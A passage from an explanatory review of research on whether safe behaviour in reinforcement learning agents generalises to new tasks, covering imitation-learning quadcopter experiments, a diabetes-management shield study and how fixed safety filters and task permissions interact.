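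A student can also have a low error and behave dangerously. The student with the unsafe teacher has an error of 24.81 on new targets because it has accurately learned to ignore the cubes. The student with the safe teacher has a much higher error but may still hit fewer cubes. To find out, Slutzky and colleagues would need to count how often each student enters a cube and compare those counts with the students' success at reaching the targets.

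They acknowledge several other limits. Agents that learn by interacting directly with an environment, as most in safe reinforcement learning do, might behave differently from students that only copy. The theory covers only linear-quadratic control, and only handling disturbances, not avoiding banned states. It allows the task to change how much deviations matter but not the penalty on actions, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for how hard it is to generalise. Within those limits, their result makes it unwise to assume that an agent that does new tasks well will also do them safely. It doesn't show that safe generalisation is impossible, and they suggest that better ways of representing tasks and safety requirements could make the relationship between the two easier to learn.

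### New patients are not new tasks

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a broadly similar result for a different kind of change. They tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes management, covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that had satisfied their safety constraints during training frequently violated them on new patients.

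Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a safety filter based on a learned model of the patient's dynamics. The shield increased the time blood glucose stayed within the target range by 13–14% for two strong baselines, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. It also reduced glucose variability and a clinical measure of risk.

Slutzky and colleagues cite this study as evidence that safe behaviour often fails to generalise across tasks. But if a task is what the agent is rewarded for, a new patient changes the environment rather than the task, because the aim is still to control blood glucose but the patient's body responds differently to treatment. The result shows that a learned policy can become unsafe when the dynamics change, and that a filter can restore some of the lost safety. It provides no direct evidence about a new reward in a familiar environment.

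Some of the other studies they cite also vary something other than the task, such as one on how typing errors in prompts affect the safety of language models. A brief search found no other controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained a language-model agent to be safe on some tasks and measured its safety on others. The CRM experiment is therefore the most direct evidence available, but it tested only one small model in one kind of software.

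### How a filter changes the problem

These results seem to conflict with Oh and colleagues' proof that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the return an agent can eventually earn safely, because if safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks, we wouldn't expect one filter to serve any number of them. Neither paper compares the two results, so the following explanation is an inference from their assumptions.

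The two theorems use different definitions of safety. A robust controller has to protect the current task's reward against disturbances, so its definition of safety includes Q, and the safe controller has to change when Q does. A failure set is defined without a reward, so a filter for it checks every action the same way whether the quadcopter is flying north or south. Because a fixed filter doesn't change with the task, its Lipschitz constant with respect to the task is zero.

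With a fixed filter, the agent therefore does not have to learn how safe behaviour depends on the task. In the quadcopter experiment, a filter that knew the positions of the 25 cubes could block any action that would make a collision unavoidable, even on the way to a target that no teacher had visited. If the filter was accurate, the agent's errors would no longer cause collisions.

Even with the filter, the agent would still have to learn a successful route. A student that had copied direct flights might head straight for a cube and hover in front of it, much as Tabbara and colleagues' scripted robot arm jittered in front of obstacles. The no-loss theorem guarantees the best safe return only for an agent that has fully learned the new task with the filter in place. An agent that would have acted unsafely without the filter may instead fail to finish the task. This is a great improvement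 if collisions are dangerous, but the agent still loses return.

Putting the same filter on both quadcopter students would test this explanation. If it is right, both should avoid the cubes on new targets and differ only in how often they reach those targets. The student with the safe teacher might then do better despite its larger imitation error, because it has learned from examples that include detours.

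The explanation holds only if the failure set stays the same across tasks. In the example with three actions, a filter made for task 1 blocks z and allows x. On task 2, the same filter blocks the best permitted action and allows the forbidden one. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one failure set at a time.

A designer can restore the theorem's conditions by including the current permissions in the state. The filter then allows x and y under task 1's permissions, and y and z under task 2's. The agent can earn 10 on each task. The filter still doesn't need the reward, but somebody has to supply the right permissions for every new task.

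Some limits on a software agent are easy to specify. A company can list the folders that the agent may open for a given job, and ordinary access controls can enforce the list without learning. Other limits are harder to state in advance, such as not contacting more customers than the user would consider reasonable. If a learned filter has to infer these limits from the user's request, the problem of generalising to new tasks moves from the agent to the filter. Tabbara and colleagues' language-conditioned filter had this difficulty when a robot arm had to avoid objects missing from training.
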